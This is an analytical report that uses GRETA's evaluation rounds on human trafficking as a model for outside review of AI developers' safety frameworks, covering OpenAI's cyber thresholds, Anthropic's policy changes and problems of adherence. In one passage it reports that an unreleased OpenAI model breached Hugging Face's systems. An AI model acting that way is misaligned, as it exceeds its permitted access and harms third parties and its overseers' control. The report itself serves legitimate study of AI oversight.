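# GRETA's evaluation rounds as a model for reviewing AI developers' safety frameworks, and what they show about reports without sanctions

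## What is GRETA, and what is an AI developer's safety framework?

The Group of Experts on Action against Trafficking in Human Beings (GRETA) is a panel of 15 independent experts that checks how states carry out a European treaty against human trafficking. Since 2009 it has sent questionnaires to governments, visited countries and published reports on what it found. It cannot punish a government that ignores a report.

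Several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders would like to know whether the companies follow their frameworks and whether the frameworks are any good. An outside reviewer may well have no more power to punish a company than GRETA has to punish a state. GRETA's long record offers evidence of how much published expert reports can achieve without that power.

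### The Convention and the two bodies that monitor it

Article 4 of the Council of Europe's treaty (2005) defines human trafficking by three elements: an action, such as recruiting, moving or holding people; a means, such as force, threats, deception or abuse of their vulnerability; and the purpose of exploiting them, for example in prostitution or forced labour. If a trafficker has used any of the listed means, the victim's consent is irrelevant. If the victim is a child, prosecutors do not have to show that any of these means were used.

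The treaty is the Council of Europe Convention on Action against Trafficking in Human Beings ("the Convention"). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. The Convention opened for signature on 16 May 2005 and entered into force on 1 February 2008, after its tenth ratification. The Council of Europe now lists 48 parties, which are its 46 members plus Belarus and Israel. Only 18 states had joined when the parties elected the first members of GRETA, according to GRETA's *14th General Report* (2025).

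States that join take on duties of prevention, victim protection and prosecution. Prevention covers information campaigns, social and economic programmes for people at risk, and border controls. Under the protection articles, states must train officials to recognise victims, and victims gain rights to assistance, a period of recovery and reflection, a renewable residence permit and compensation. The prosecution articles require states to make trafficking a crime and to investigate it. They include one rule that matters a good deal in GRETA's work, the non-punishment provision of Article 26, which concerns victims who broke the law because their traffickers compelled them to. States must make it possible for such victims to escape punishment. (The Council of Europe also counts a fourth heading, partnerships, for co-operation between states and with civil society.)

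GRETA and the Committee of the Parties monitor how the parties carry out the convention. GRETA's members serve as individuals, and no two may hold the same nationality. The Committee, made up of government representatives, elects GRETA's members and uses GRETA's reports to make recommendations to the government concerned. GRETA started work in February 2009 and proceeds in evaluation rounds, cycles of several years in which it examines every party on the same theme.

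### What "without sanctions" means

Here, a sanction means a penalty, such as a fine, a suspension, an aid cut or a blacklisting, that the reviewer or a body acting formally on its findings can impose. Article 38 of the Convention, which sets out GRETA's whole procedure, provides for no sanctions and no binding judgments. GRETA publishes its report together with any comments from the government. The Committee of the Parties may then adopt recommendations and, if it sees the need, set a deadline for the government to report on what it has done.

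The Convention is binding international law, and Article 38 obliges parties to answer GRETA's questionnaires. States must punish traffickers under their own criminal law, but the Convention sets no penalty for a state that GRETA finds has not met its obligations. Article 46 also lets any party withdraw on roughly three months' notice.

The European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the same organisation as GRETA but works under a different treaty, issues binding judgments against states, and some of them concern trafficking. GRETA listed two from October 2024, against Spain and Slovakia. GRETA has no procedure for individual complaints, and Article 38 provides no route from a GRETA report to the Court. But a government that changes its law after a critical GRETA report may also have had the Court in mind, so "without sanctions" describes GRETA's procedure, not all the pressures on a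 state.

A critical report can also embarrass a minister or give an opposition party grounds to attack the government, but neither GRETA nor the Committee imposes these informal pressures or controls how strong they are. By contrast, the US State Department's annual Trafficking in Persons Report grades countries, and a low grade can lead to restrictions on aid.

Helga Gayer, GRETA's president until the end of 2024, acknowledged in the *14th General Report* that states had carried out some repeated recommendations only partly or not at all. She gave lack of resources, prioritisation or political will as possible reasons. She wrote that the Committee of the Parties should encourage governments to act, which is about the strongest response the Convention allows.

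### The parts of a safety framework

A safety framework usually contains capability thresholds, tests of whether a model has reached them, safeguards required at each threshold, and rules about what the company may do until those safeguards are ready. It also names the people who make these decisions. The cybersecurity part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, shows how these elements fit together.

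OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. A High model needs strong safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

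OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. It based the finding on automated benchmarks and on expert-led tests in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, which it now judged sufficient for release.

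The announcement does not show whether OpenAI obeyed its own clause. Delaying parts of development may not count as halting development. But the clause applies only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and the company could answer that it had done so by the time it made the finding. To judge this, an outsider would need to know when staff first had good evidence that Astra was Critical, when they settled the standard, and what training took place in between.

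Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is structured differently. Anthropic calls it a voluntary framework. Its central table lists capability thresholds and, in separate columns, what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This is a large change from the first version, published in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, recounts that the first version promised to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, reasoning that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less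 safe.

Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay, which applies if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Otherwise, its main tool is a Risk Report, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months to explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is a member of staff, normally make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

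OpenAI's clause is close to a rule that a company either keeps or breaks, though the Astra case shows how much room there is for dispute. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewer would more often have to judge the quality of an argument.

Both companies can also rewrite their documents. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions in under three years. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said it was still working on a way to codify its practices for training runs. Some legal duties now apply, and OpenAI covers those in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. By comparison, an amendment to the trafficking Convention needs the unanimous consent of the parties and takes effect only after all of them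 have accepted it, so no state can weaken the standards on its own before GRETA evaluates it.

### Three questions for any review

"Is this country dealing with trafficking properly?" and "Is this company safe?" each combine several questions. It helps to separate adequacy (are the rules good enough?), adherence (do people follow them?) and effect (does following them reduce the harm?), because a state or a company can do well on one and badly on another.

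GRETA can assess whether a country's laws are adequate. If a criminal code has no rule that spares trafficking victims punishment for crimes they were forced to commit, GRETA can compare the code with Article 26 and report the gap, even if the country's judges apply the code faithfully.

One AI example is Anthropic's threshold for models that could substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. For these models, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses for less dangerous models, across a wider range of uses. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding and would probably require security at about "SL4", a level the research organisation RAND defined with highly capable state attackers in mind. Anthropic could therefore follow its plan fully and still fall short of what it recommends. Checking the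 company's conduct against the plan would not show whether the plan is adequate.

A safety framework is closer to a state's own anti-trafficking law or action plan than to the Convention, because the developer writes it for itself. GRETA judges those national laws and plans against the Convention, a treaty that 48 states have accepted. The comparison with GRETA is weaker on this point, because a reviewer who wanted to judge whether a safety framework is adequate would first have to find an equivalent of the treaty.

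Adherence is about practice. In 2024, Greek civil society organisations told GRETA that nobody was properly identifying trafficking victims among the people held in a closed centre for asylum seekers on the island of Samos. GRETA sent the government an urgent request for information, and the authorities replied with an overview of their identification procedure. That could not answer a complaint about what happened in the centre, so GRETA asked for more information and kept the case open.

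In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It also reported that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they might have understated what the model could do. Anthropic (2026) still lists these lapses on its policy page and judges that they posed minimal risk. One remedy was to extend the interval between evaluations from three months to six, with the stated aim of avoiding rushed and poorer tests. That may have been sensible, but it also made the rule easier to keep. Adherence can improve for that reason alone, and a reviewer who looked only at adherence would record the change as progress.

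Most proposals for outside checks on frameworks concern adherence. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* defines such a review as an independent party's assessment of whether a company is complying with its framework. Anthropic's policy provides for one about once a year and limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". GRETA's remit is wider, though none of its grades depends on whether trafficking has fallen. According to the Council of Europe's *Monitoring procedure*, GRETA uses its strongest grade of recommendation, "urge", when national law or policy does not comply with the Convention, or when the law is in place but the state is not carrying out a key obligation. A count of "urge" recommendations therefore combines failures of adequacy with failures of adherence.

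Effect is the hardest of the three to establish in either field. GRETA's *15th General Report* (2026) credits the Convention with real progress in national law and practice, but also says that trafficking persists and that one form of it, in which traffickers force people to commit crimes, is growing rapidly. The number of identified victims of this form is rising. That could mean that more people are suffering it, or that the police have become better at recognising victims whom they used to arrest as offenders, so the count alone does not show whether policy is working.

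Reviewers of AI safety frameworks often have no outcomes to count. OpenAI's framework is aimed at harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a year without such a disaster is weak evidence that the framework prevented one. Smaller incidents are more informative but hard to interpret. In 2026, while OpenAI's framework was in place, one of the company's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After running tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the breach. If that is right, the company had working safeguards but had not applied them to the unreleased model, and a reviewer who checked only its product launches might have found nothing wrong.

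## How does GRETA evaluate a country?

GRETA takes each country through the same steps in every evaluation round, from a questionnaire to the government's account of what it has done since the report. In Romania's latest evaluation, about 20 months passed between the questionnaire and the published report.

### The 15 experts and their staff

Governments choose GRETA's members but may not tell them what to conclude. Under the Council of Europe's *Rules on the election procedure of the members* (2013), each state party can nominate up to three candidates, chosen through a transparent procedure designed to find the best-qualified people. The Committee of the Parties then votes in rounds. A candidate needs a majority of the votes cast, and at most three candidates can win seats per round. The Committee must prioritize filling gaps in expertise, then gaps in geography, legal tradition and the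 balance between men and women. GRETA has 15 seats and no two members share a nationality, so at least 33 of the 48 parties have no national on it.

Members serve four-year terms, with a limit of two. In November 2024 the Committee filled eight of the seats, re-electing four members and choosing four new ones. Only governments can nominate candidates, so a first-term member who hopes to stay on has a reason not to annoy the ministry at home. As a safeguard, GRETA's *Rules of procedure for evaluating implementation of the Council of Europe Convention* (2014) keep members off the delegation that visits their own country. The rules don't bar them from voting on the report, but adoption takes two-thirds of the votes cast, so a single vote will rarely matter.

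The election rules also deal with conflicts of interest. A civil servant may sit on GRETA, but someone who makes decisions about anti-trafficking policy, in government or another organisation, may not if that job could conflict with evaluating states. Candidates have to disclose any such post in their CVs, which the Council of Europe publishes unless the candidate objects. The Committee can end a member's term early if it finds that the member no longer qualifies.

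GRETA's current president, for example, holds a public office that monitors Dutch policy but does not make it. Conny Rijken, whom the members elected in March 2025, is the Dutch National Rapporteur on Human Trafficking and Sexual Violence against Children.

Expertise is harder to guarantee than independence. In *The Global Problem of Sex Trafficking in Women*, a doctoral thesis in law, Manavalan (2017) observed that the great majority of GRETA's members at the time had worked in law, and inferred that its reports do not go far beyond formal legal analysis. That inference may be too hasty, since it rests on the members' biographies, and GRETA's questionnaires include many questions about money, staffing and results. But a panel of lawyers will probably find it easier to spot a missing clause in a criminal code than a badly run shelter.

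A small secretariat supports GRETA's members and also serves the Committee of the Parties. In its first general report, GRETA (2011) complained that it had only seven officials, and enough money for ten evaluations a year when it needed to carry out twelve. At the end of 2025, it listed 11 staff, plus three who worked on co-operation projects. Over the same period, the number of parties grew from 34 to 48. Manavalan judged the secretariat understaffed in 2017, when it was the same size as in 2025.

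GRETA gets its money from the Council of Europe and the states it evaluates. Some of these states have paid extra. Finland gave €100,000 towards a secure system for exchanging documents with governments, and Spain added €20,000.

GRETA's members meet in Strasbourg three times a year, for five days at a time. In 2024 they used those 15 days to consider 12 draft reports, adopt 12 final ones and discuss what 11 governments had done since their last evaluation, among other business. That leaves well under a day for each report, so the quality of an evaluation must depend heavily on the secretariat and on the rapporteurs, the members GRETA appoints to prepare each country's report.

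### The theme and the questionnaire

GRETA chooses which parts of the Convention to examine in each round. The first round gave an overview of how each state was carrying out the treaty. In the second, GRETA looked at the effects of laws and policies, with particular attention to children and new trends in trafficking. The third dealt with victims' access to justice, including legal help and compensation. The fourth, which began in 2023, is about what makes people vulnerable to trafficking and how states try to prevent it. It also covers how traffickers and the authorities who pursue them use technology.

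The questionnaire for each round is public. Each government appoints a contact person, who passes the questions to the relevant ministries and agencies and combines their answers into one reply. The first ten countries had more than six months to reply, from February to September 2010. GRETA has since cut the time to four months.

GRETA wrote its *Questionnaire for the evaluation of the implementation* (2018) for the third round. The longest of the questionnaire's three parts covers that round's theme. GRETA asked, for example, how long trafficking trials take on average and whether victims can bring claims against the state if its officials fail to protect them. It also asked for examples of how governments apply the non-punishment provision.

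Another part of the questionnaire differs from country to country. It begins with general questions about recent developments, then lists recommendations from GRETA's previous report on that country. The government must explain what it has done about each one. GRETA introduced this part to follow up on old problems without asking every country the same questions again. Without such follow-up, a government could ignore the previous round's criticism once the theme changed.

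In the last part, GRETA asked for statistics. On compensation, it requested the number of victims who claimed it, the number who were granted it, and the number who actually received it. These numbers can differ widely. A state may have a sound compensation law and courts that apply it, but victims may still get nothing because traffickers hide their money. GRETA also asked whether the authorities had enforced or suspended prison sentences. With such figures, GRETA can judge adherence, and to a lesser extent effect, better than it could by reading the law alone. However, governments supply the figures, and a state with poor records will have little to report.

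GRETA publishes a government's reply unless the government objects. If the reply is incomplete or unclear, GRETA can ask for more information, and it keeps those further answers confidential unless the government wants them published.

### Evidence from outside the government

GRETA may send the same questionnaire to non-governmental organisations (NGOs). It looks for groups that work on trafficking, have reliable sources and can check what they are told. GRETA keeps their replies confidential unless they ask it to publish them, which is the reverse of its usual rule.

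An NGO that receives state funding might want this protection. In Albania, for instance, NGOs run three of the four specialised shelters for trafficking victims, and the state helps to fund them. The manager of such a shelter could hesitate to criticise the ministry in a document that the ministry will read. Manavalan reports that GRETA has received more replies from NGOs since its first round, and credits the confidentiality rule. The rule may have helped, but it also applied during the first round, and NGOs may have replied more because they had become more familiar with GRETA.

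Because of confidentiality, the government may also have to answer a criticism without seeing the evidence behind it, and readers of the final report may struggle to judge how strong that evidence was.

The arrangement works only where GRETA has independent organisations to consult. In its report on 2024, GRETA expressed concern that some states were trying to exclude civil society from anti-trafficking work. If a government succeeds, GRETA loses one of its main checks on the official reply.

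### The country visit

GRETA's rules allow it to visit a country if it needs to supplement the written evidence or see how measures work in practice. In its report on 2025, however, GRETA called visits an essential part of its evaluations.

The delegation consists of the rapporteurs, sometimes with other members, and at least one person from the secretariat. It can bring interpreters and specialists. Manavalan points out that GRETA needs no invitation, whereas the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on trafficking can visit a state only if invited. GRETA does tell the government in advance that it is coming, and it arranges the official meetings with the contact person. But it sets the programme itself and contacts NGOs directly, so the government does not choose which critics the delegation will hear.

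Nine of GRETA's 12 country visits in 2025 lasted five days. The visits to Luxembourg and Slovenia lasted four days each. The visit to France lasted ten, and included stops at a migrant detention centre in French Guiana and an emergency shelter for asylum seekers in Martinique. In the first week of December, GRETA had delegations in Ireland, North Macedonia and Serbia at the same time.

During these visits GRETA met police officers, prosecutors, judges, labour inspectors and social workers. It held separate meetings with ombudsmen and other human rights institutions, and consulted NGOs, trade unions, lawyers and people who had been trafficked. It visited specialised shelters and spoke in confidence with victims who were willing to talk. In several countries it also visited immigration detention centres, because some of the people held there may be victims nobody has identified.

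A delegation can see only a few places in five days, and the people who run them may well know it is coming. A visit is therefore probably better for finding out whether staff know a procedure and have the means to follow it than for measuring how often they follow it. But unlike a written reply, a visit lets GRETA question people who are not responsible for the policy.

Belarus is the exception to the usual country visit, because the Council of Europe has suspended co-operation with it. GRETA sent Belarus the third-round questionnaire on 23 January 2025 and received a reply on 11 June, but found that it could not visit. It held online meetings with officials and organisations in November and December instead, so that it could still prepare a draft report.

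GRETA attributes the obstacle to a decision by its own parent organisation and does not mention any refusal by Belarus. The Council of Europe's *Rules of Procedure of the Committee of the Parties* (2023) say that the Committee can exclude a state in this position from its meetings and stop it from nominating candidates for GRETA, but the state keeps its duties under the Convention and must still contribute to the monitoring budget. Governments evidently wanted to isolate such a state without releasing it from scrutiny.

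Online meetings are a weak replacement for a visit. Officials can describe a shelter or a detention centre on a call, but GRETA cannot walk through it or talk to someone it happens to meet there, so the report on Belarus will probably rest more on official statements than other reports do. In Ukraine, GRETA instead postponed its visit after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and went in 2024, while the war continued.

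### The draft, the comments and the case for secrecy

After the visit, the rapporteurs write a draft with their findings, an assessment of those findings and proposals for the government. GRETA's members discuss and approve the draft at a full meeting, then send it to the government with a deadline for comments. In 2011, for example, GRETA approved drafts on Austria, Cyprus and Slovakia in March and adopted the final reports in June.

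GRETA must take into account any comments that arrive on time, but it does not have to accept them. After GRETA adopts the final report by a two-thirds majority, the government has one month to submit final comments, which GRETA publishes alongside the report. The government can therefore record its disagreement, but under the rules it cannot block publication.

Under the rules, a report should be published when the month for final comments ends, but publication often takes longer. GRETA adopted its fourth-round reports on Austria, Cyprus and Slovakia in November 2024 and published them between 11 March and 28 April 2025, four to five months later.

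GRETA's meetings are closed. It also keeps confidential the draft report, the government's comments on it, and the internal guidelines it adopted in 2010 for writing reports. NGOs can submit evidence at the start, but the procedure gives them no chance to respond to the draft. Mistakes that favour the government are therefore more likely to survive than mistakes that hurt it, which the government can correct. For example, if a ministry replies that it has opened a new shelter, a local organisation may know that the shelter has no staff, but GRETA might never think to ask.

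GRETA has defended its approach as a "constructive and confidence-based dialogue" with governments. It explained that its reports are meant to help states and can support officials who are already trying to change things. An official may admit a problem more readily in private than in public, and a government that can correct factual errors beforehand has less excuse to dismiss the report. The secrecy is also limited, because GRETA always publishes the final text. It releases a list of decisions from each meeting and publishes the meeting reports after a year.

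These are reasonable arguments, but outsiders cannot test them. A researcher would have to compare drafts with final reports to find out whether governments use the comment stage to correct errors or to soften criticism, and the drafts are confidential. GRETA could perhaps show the factual part of a draft, in confidence, to the NGOs that gave evidence. This would make leaks more likely, but it would also give someone other than the government a chance to catch mistakes.

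### Urge, consider and invite

GRETA grades its recommendations with three verbs, which the Council of Europe defines by how far a state is from complying with the Convention. GRETA's *Raportul cu privire la implementarea Convenţiei Consiliului Europei* (2012), the Romanian version of its first report on Romania, has an example of each.

| Verb | When GRETA uses it | What GRETA told Romania in 2012 |
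|---|---|---|
| Urge | The law or policy does not comply with the Convention, or the state is not carrying out a key obligation | Make sure that victims actually receive the help that Romanian law promises them, with proper funding and services of good quality |
| Consider | The state must improve further to comply fully | Tackle the causes of trafficking over the long term, for instance by helping vulnerable groups to get education and jobs |
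| Invite | The state has the right measures in place and should continue them and carry them out fully | Make sure that everyone working in the field can get training in how to identify, help and protect victims |

("Consider" is short for "GRETA considers that the authorities should".)

GRETA urged Romania to adhere to a law it already had. Victims had trouble getting medical care and somewhere to stay, and their access to help seemed to depend on whether they would co-operate with the police. GRETA also uses "urge" when a state has not set something up at all. In its third report on Moldova, it urged the authorities to create centres to assist and house male victims.

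GRETA chooses its verbs to grade compliance, and they do not directly measure how much harm a problem causes. In 2012 it used the mildest verb, "invite", for training in Romania. But if a police officer fails to recognise a victim, that person may get no shelter, lawyer or compensation, however good the rest of the system is. The example also fits the present definition of "invite" rather loosely, since GRETA was asking Romania to make sure that training reached everyone. Comparisons of the number of "urge" or "invite" recommendations across rounds should therefore allow for some change in how GRETA has used the words.

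Recommendations with the same verb can also differ greatly in scope, so compliance is harder to judge for some than for others. GRETA urged Moldova to open a centre for men, and it is fairly easy to find out whether Moldova has done so. GRETA also urged Austria to address the risks of trafficking in agriculture, which a government could claim to have done after a few meetings or only after years of farm inspections.

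GRETA also makes some points without using the three verbs. In the summary of the report on Romania, it "welcomed" a new non-punishment provision and said that access to compensation should be a priority.

### The Committee's recommendation and the state's reply

GRETA sends its final report to the Committee of the Parties. Most of the Committee's members are the diplomats who represent their countries on the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's main decision-making body. The Committee of the Parties cannot change GRETA's report, and it needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation.

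Like GRETA, the Committee meets in private. Its rules do not stop a state from voting on the recommendation addressed to it, and they forbid the Committee to exclude a member from any session, except for states in the position of Belarus. One vote among 48 will seldom change the result, but the representatives also know that their own countries will be reviewed. The choice of who would appoint a review panel for AI developers depends partly on whether experts or governments make better reviewers.

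In 2025 the Committee adopted recommendations on all 13 countries whose reports GRETA published that year, including eight at one meeting on 20 June. GRETA had published its report on Albania two days before that meeting and its report on Croatia only the day before, so journalists and NGOs had hardly any time to react before the Committee acted. If a published report embarrasses a government, most of the embarrassment is likely to come after the Committee adopts its recommendation.

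The government's reply then goes before the Committee, and the Council of Europe publishes it. GRETA also reads the replies, and in 2025 it considered six and agreed on points to pursue with each government. It also counted eight round tables that year on how to carry out its earlier recommendations, and NGOs sent it their own views on what had happened since its reports. Manavalan's 2017 objection that no mechanism existed to assess progress between rounds seems too strong given these replies and meetings, though most of them rely on what governments say about themselves. GRETA does not normally return for a full evaluation visit until the next round.

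### How long an evaluation takes

Romania was in the first group of ten countries GRETA evaluated and has now been through the fourth round. The dates marked as planned come from GRETA's timetables.

| Step | First round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| GRETA sends the questionnaire | 11 February 2010 | March 2024 |
| Reply due | 1 September 2010 | July 2024 |
| Visit | 23–27 May 2011 | September–December 2024 (planned) |
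| GRETA discusses the draft | September 2011 (planned) | March 2025 (planned) |
| Report published | 31 May 2012 | 12 November 2025 |
| Questionnaire to publication | more than 27 months | about 20 months |

In the first round, Romania sent GRETA its written answers one day before the deadline. Almost nine months later, two GRETA members and one official from the secretariat spent five days in the country. They met ministries and other public bodies, met NGOs separately, and saw local officials in the city of Galați. The Council of Europe's *GRETA Romania* (2012), a news item announcing the report, appeared a year after the visit, when the government's answers were 21 months old.

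Some of that delay occurred because GRETA was just starting up. It had sent its questionnaire to all ten countries at once, and Romania's draft was among the last three it took up. In the fourth round, GRETA sends questionnaires to smaller groups of countries throughout the period, and it planned a much shorter gap between Romania's reply and the visit. The Committee adopted its recommendation to Romania on 18 December 2025, five weeks after publication.

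GRETA made 13 visits and adopted 12 final reports in 2024, then made 12 visits and published 13 reports in 2025. At 12 countries a year, it would cover all 48 parties in four years, the standard length of a round under its rules. The actual cycle is longer. The fourth round is scheduled to run from July 2023 to July 2028 and includes only 42 countries, because the other six have yet to complete the third. Romania's four questionnaires have come about four years and eight months apart on average.

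A slow review cycle does less harm when the standard hardly changes, as with the Convention. AI developers rewrite their safety frameworks so often that a reviewer who took 20 months to produce a report could easily be assessing a version the company had already replaced.

### The urgent procedure

GRETA can send a state an urgent request for information without waiting for the next round if it has reliable evidence of a problem that needs immediate attention. This power comes from Rule 7 of its evaluation rules, as GRETA amended them in November 2014. The purpose must be to prevent serious violations of the Convention, or to limit their number or scale. Between full meetings, the president and two vice-presidents can send the request on GRETA's behalf.

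If the answer does not settle the matter, GRETA can appoint rapporteurs to look into it and, if necessary, send them to the country. It then gives its findings to the government and publishes them with any comments the government makes. GRETA used the procedure for Italy and Greece in 2016, for Hungary in 2017, and for Greece again in 2024.

The 2024 case was the complaint about the closed centre for asylum seekers on Samos. Greece was between its second and third evaluations, so GRETA could not have examined the complaint soon under the ordinary procedure.

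The government answered the urgent request by describing its procedure. GRETA then asked for more information, though it could have closed the case or sent a delegation. Its annual report for 2024 mentions no visit to the centre under the urgent procedure. After that exchange, GRETA had only the organisations' reports and the government's written description of its rules.

GRETA can also question a government less formally than through the urgent procedure. People and organisations regularly write to it about problems in particular countries, and its members discuss these messages at their full meetings. Sometimes GRETA then writes to the authorities to ask about the problems. Under the urgent procedure, it can follow its questions with a visit and published findings.

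## Have states done what GRETA told them to do?

Many states have changed their laws after a GRETA report, but the treatment of victims has changed much less. GRETA does not rank states or score them on how many recommendations they have carried out. Anyone who wants an overall answer has to work it out from counts of how many states have adopted a particular law and how many GRETA has "urged" to act on a particular issue.

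### The non-punishment provision

The recommendation to adopt a non-punishment provision is the easiest to count, because a state's law either contains a specific provision or it does not. GRETA had evaluated 47 states by the end of 2025, and it lists 22 that had such a provision at their last evaluation. It also names ten states that adopted one after their first evaluation. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Latvia, Slovakia and the United Kingdom did so before their second evaluation, and Andorra, Belgium, Montenegro and North Macedonia before their third.

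These figures contain an error, because GRETA counts Montenegro among the ten but not among the 22. Elsewhere in the same annual report, GRETA dates Montenegro's provision to December 2023 and describes it as a response to the third evaluation, so the change must have come later than GRETA's count implies. The true total is probably 23.

Of the 34 states that began without a provision, ten, or 29%, later adopted one. GRETA's list of 22 states includes nine of those ten, and the count of 34 assumes that the other 13 on the list had a provision from the start. The Council of Europe's *9th General Report on GRETA's Activities* (2020) supports that assumption for 11 of the 13. The other two, Belarus and Greece, had not yet completed a second evaluation. If both were late adopters, the share would be 12 of 36, or a third.

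About three in ten is a modest result for a reform that needs no new buildings and few new staff. But a specific provision is only one way to comply with the Convention. GRETA reports that Austria, Croatia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Serbia, which are not on the list of 22, have guidance for prosecutors and police. In Poland and Serbia, prosecutors have dropped charges by relying directly on Article 26 of the Convention. GRETA is still wary of doing without a specific rule, because the outcome for a victim may then depend on which prosecutor handles the case. General defences such as duress are often narrower, or require the victim to prove them.

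The count also leaves out improvements to existing provisions. Slovakia's provision covered only minor offences until the government extended it to all offences, following a GRETA recommendation. Latvia extended its provision to administrative offences, also after GRETA had asked it to.

### What GRETA urged, round by round

The "urge" counts cover many more issues. In the first round, GRETA urged 20 of 35 states to stop making help for victims depend, in practice, on co-operation with the police. In the second, it urged only 10 of 42. States also made progress on the recovery and reflection period, a stay of at least 30 days in which a presumed victim can recover and decide whether to help the authorities. The share of states that GRETA urged on this point fell from 86% to 67%.

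On non-punishment, the share fell from 46% of 35 states to 38% of 42, which is 16 states both times. The second group was larger and partly different, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much any one state improved.

The widest gaps concerned children. According to the Council of Europe's overview of the second round, GRETA urged 39 of the 42 states to improve how they identify child victims, and 33 to improve the help they give them. It classed 26 of the 39 recommendations on identification as "full urges", for an important failure to meet the Convention, and the other 13 as "partial urges", for failures in only some respects.

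A fairer comparison follows the same states from one round to the next. The Council of Europe's *13th General Report* (2023) gives third-round totals for the 35 states that GRETA had evaluated in that round by the end of 2023. GRETA had also evaluated all 35 in the second round, and the country lists from that round show how many of them it urged then.

| Issue | States urged in the second round | States urged in the third round |
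|---|---|---|
| Compensation, from traffickers or the state | 26 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| Investigation, prosecution and sentencing | 15 of 35 | 28 of 35 |
| Legal assistance and free legal aid | 23 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| Non-punishment | 12 of 35 | 12 of 35 |

The jump in the second row probably reflects closer scrutiny rather than a sharp decline in police and courts over a few years. The third round's theme was victims' access to justice, and GRETA examined trials and compensation much more closely than before. This makes the improvement in legal aid more convincing, since GRETA urged fewer states to act on it despite the closer scrutiny.

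Some states improved on non-punishment, although the total did not change. North Macedonia, for example, was one of the 12 in the second round and adopted a provision before its third evaluation. Other states must have taken the place of those that improved.

A low count does not always mean states are doing well. In the third round, GRETA found gaps in psychological help for victims in most states, but did not urge any of those states to address them.

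### Where the law changed and practice did not

The gap between law and practice is clearest in compensation. The Council of Europe's overview of the third round concludes that most states have the necessary laws, but victims rarely get any money. In Italy, a state fund offered victims up to €1,500 each, but few had applied and none had been paid. In Bulgaria, the conditions for state compensation were so strict that only one victim had ever received it.

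A victim's claim for compensation can fail at several points, and a new law can fix one without fixing the others. Victims without a specialised lawyer usually do not make a claim. If a victim does, the criminal court may send her to a civil court, where she could wait for years and have to pay the costs if she loses. If she wins, the trafficker may have no assets left because the police did not find and freeze them early enough. Some states pay compensation themselves, but only after the victim has tried and failed to get it from the trafficker.

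The problem can be solved. In the Netherlands, prosecutors help victims claim compensation during the criminal trial. If the trafficker has not paid within eight months of the final conviction, a state agency pays the victim and then tries to recover the money.

A similar gap exists in the laws against knowingly using a trafficking victim's services. In the second round, 17 states had made this a separate offence for all forms of exploitation, but only five could report any court cases.

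Non-punishment provisions also fail in practice, usually because nobody recognises the victim in time. Albania has had a provision since 2013, but GRETA has still received reports of courts convicting children of drug trafficking when the children may have been victims of human trafficking. In Denmark, where prosecutors have had guidelines on non-punishment since 2015, a man whom traffickers had used for criminal activities spent eight months in prison for drug possession before anyone identified him as a victim. His sentence also included a deportation order and a six-year ban on returning.

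France has no specific non-punishment provision. Of the victims of forced criminality whom NGOs there assisted in 2024, 94% had faced prosecution for acts they committed while traffickers were exploiting them, and 76% had been convicted at least once. These percentages may be too high for victims in general, since some may reach an NGO because they were arrested, but they are still hard to reconcile with a working non-punishment rule.

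This gap also matters for a panel reviewing AI developers. A company can rewrite its safety framework much faster than it can change how its staff work, so a panel that judged its success by counting amended documents would probably overestimate it.

### Victims identified and traffickers convicted

The rise in the number of victims that states identify each year is weak evidence of success. The Council of Europe reports that the number rose by 44% in three years, from 10,598 in 2015 to 15,310 in 2018. Nearly four fifths of the increase came from the United Kingdom, whose figure counts everyone referred as a possible victim, including people the authorities did not go on to recognise. Among the thirty states that supplied figures for both years, the combined total rose by 12% if the United Kingdom is excluded, and fell by 5% if France is excluded as well.

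States also count victims differently. Some include anyone who shows signs of having been trafficked, while others count only victims formally identified in criminal proceedings. So the total cannot show whether Europe as a whole became better at finding victims.

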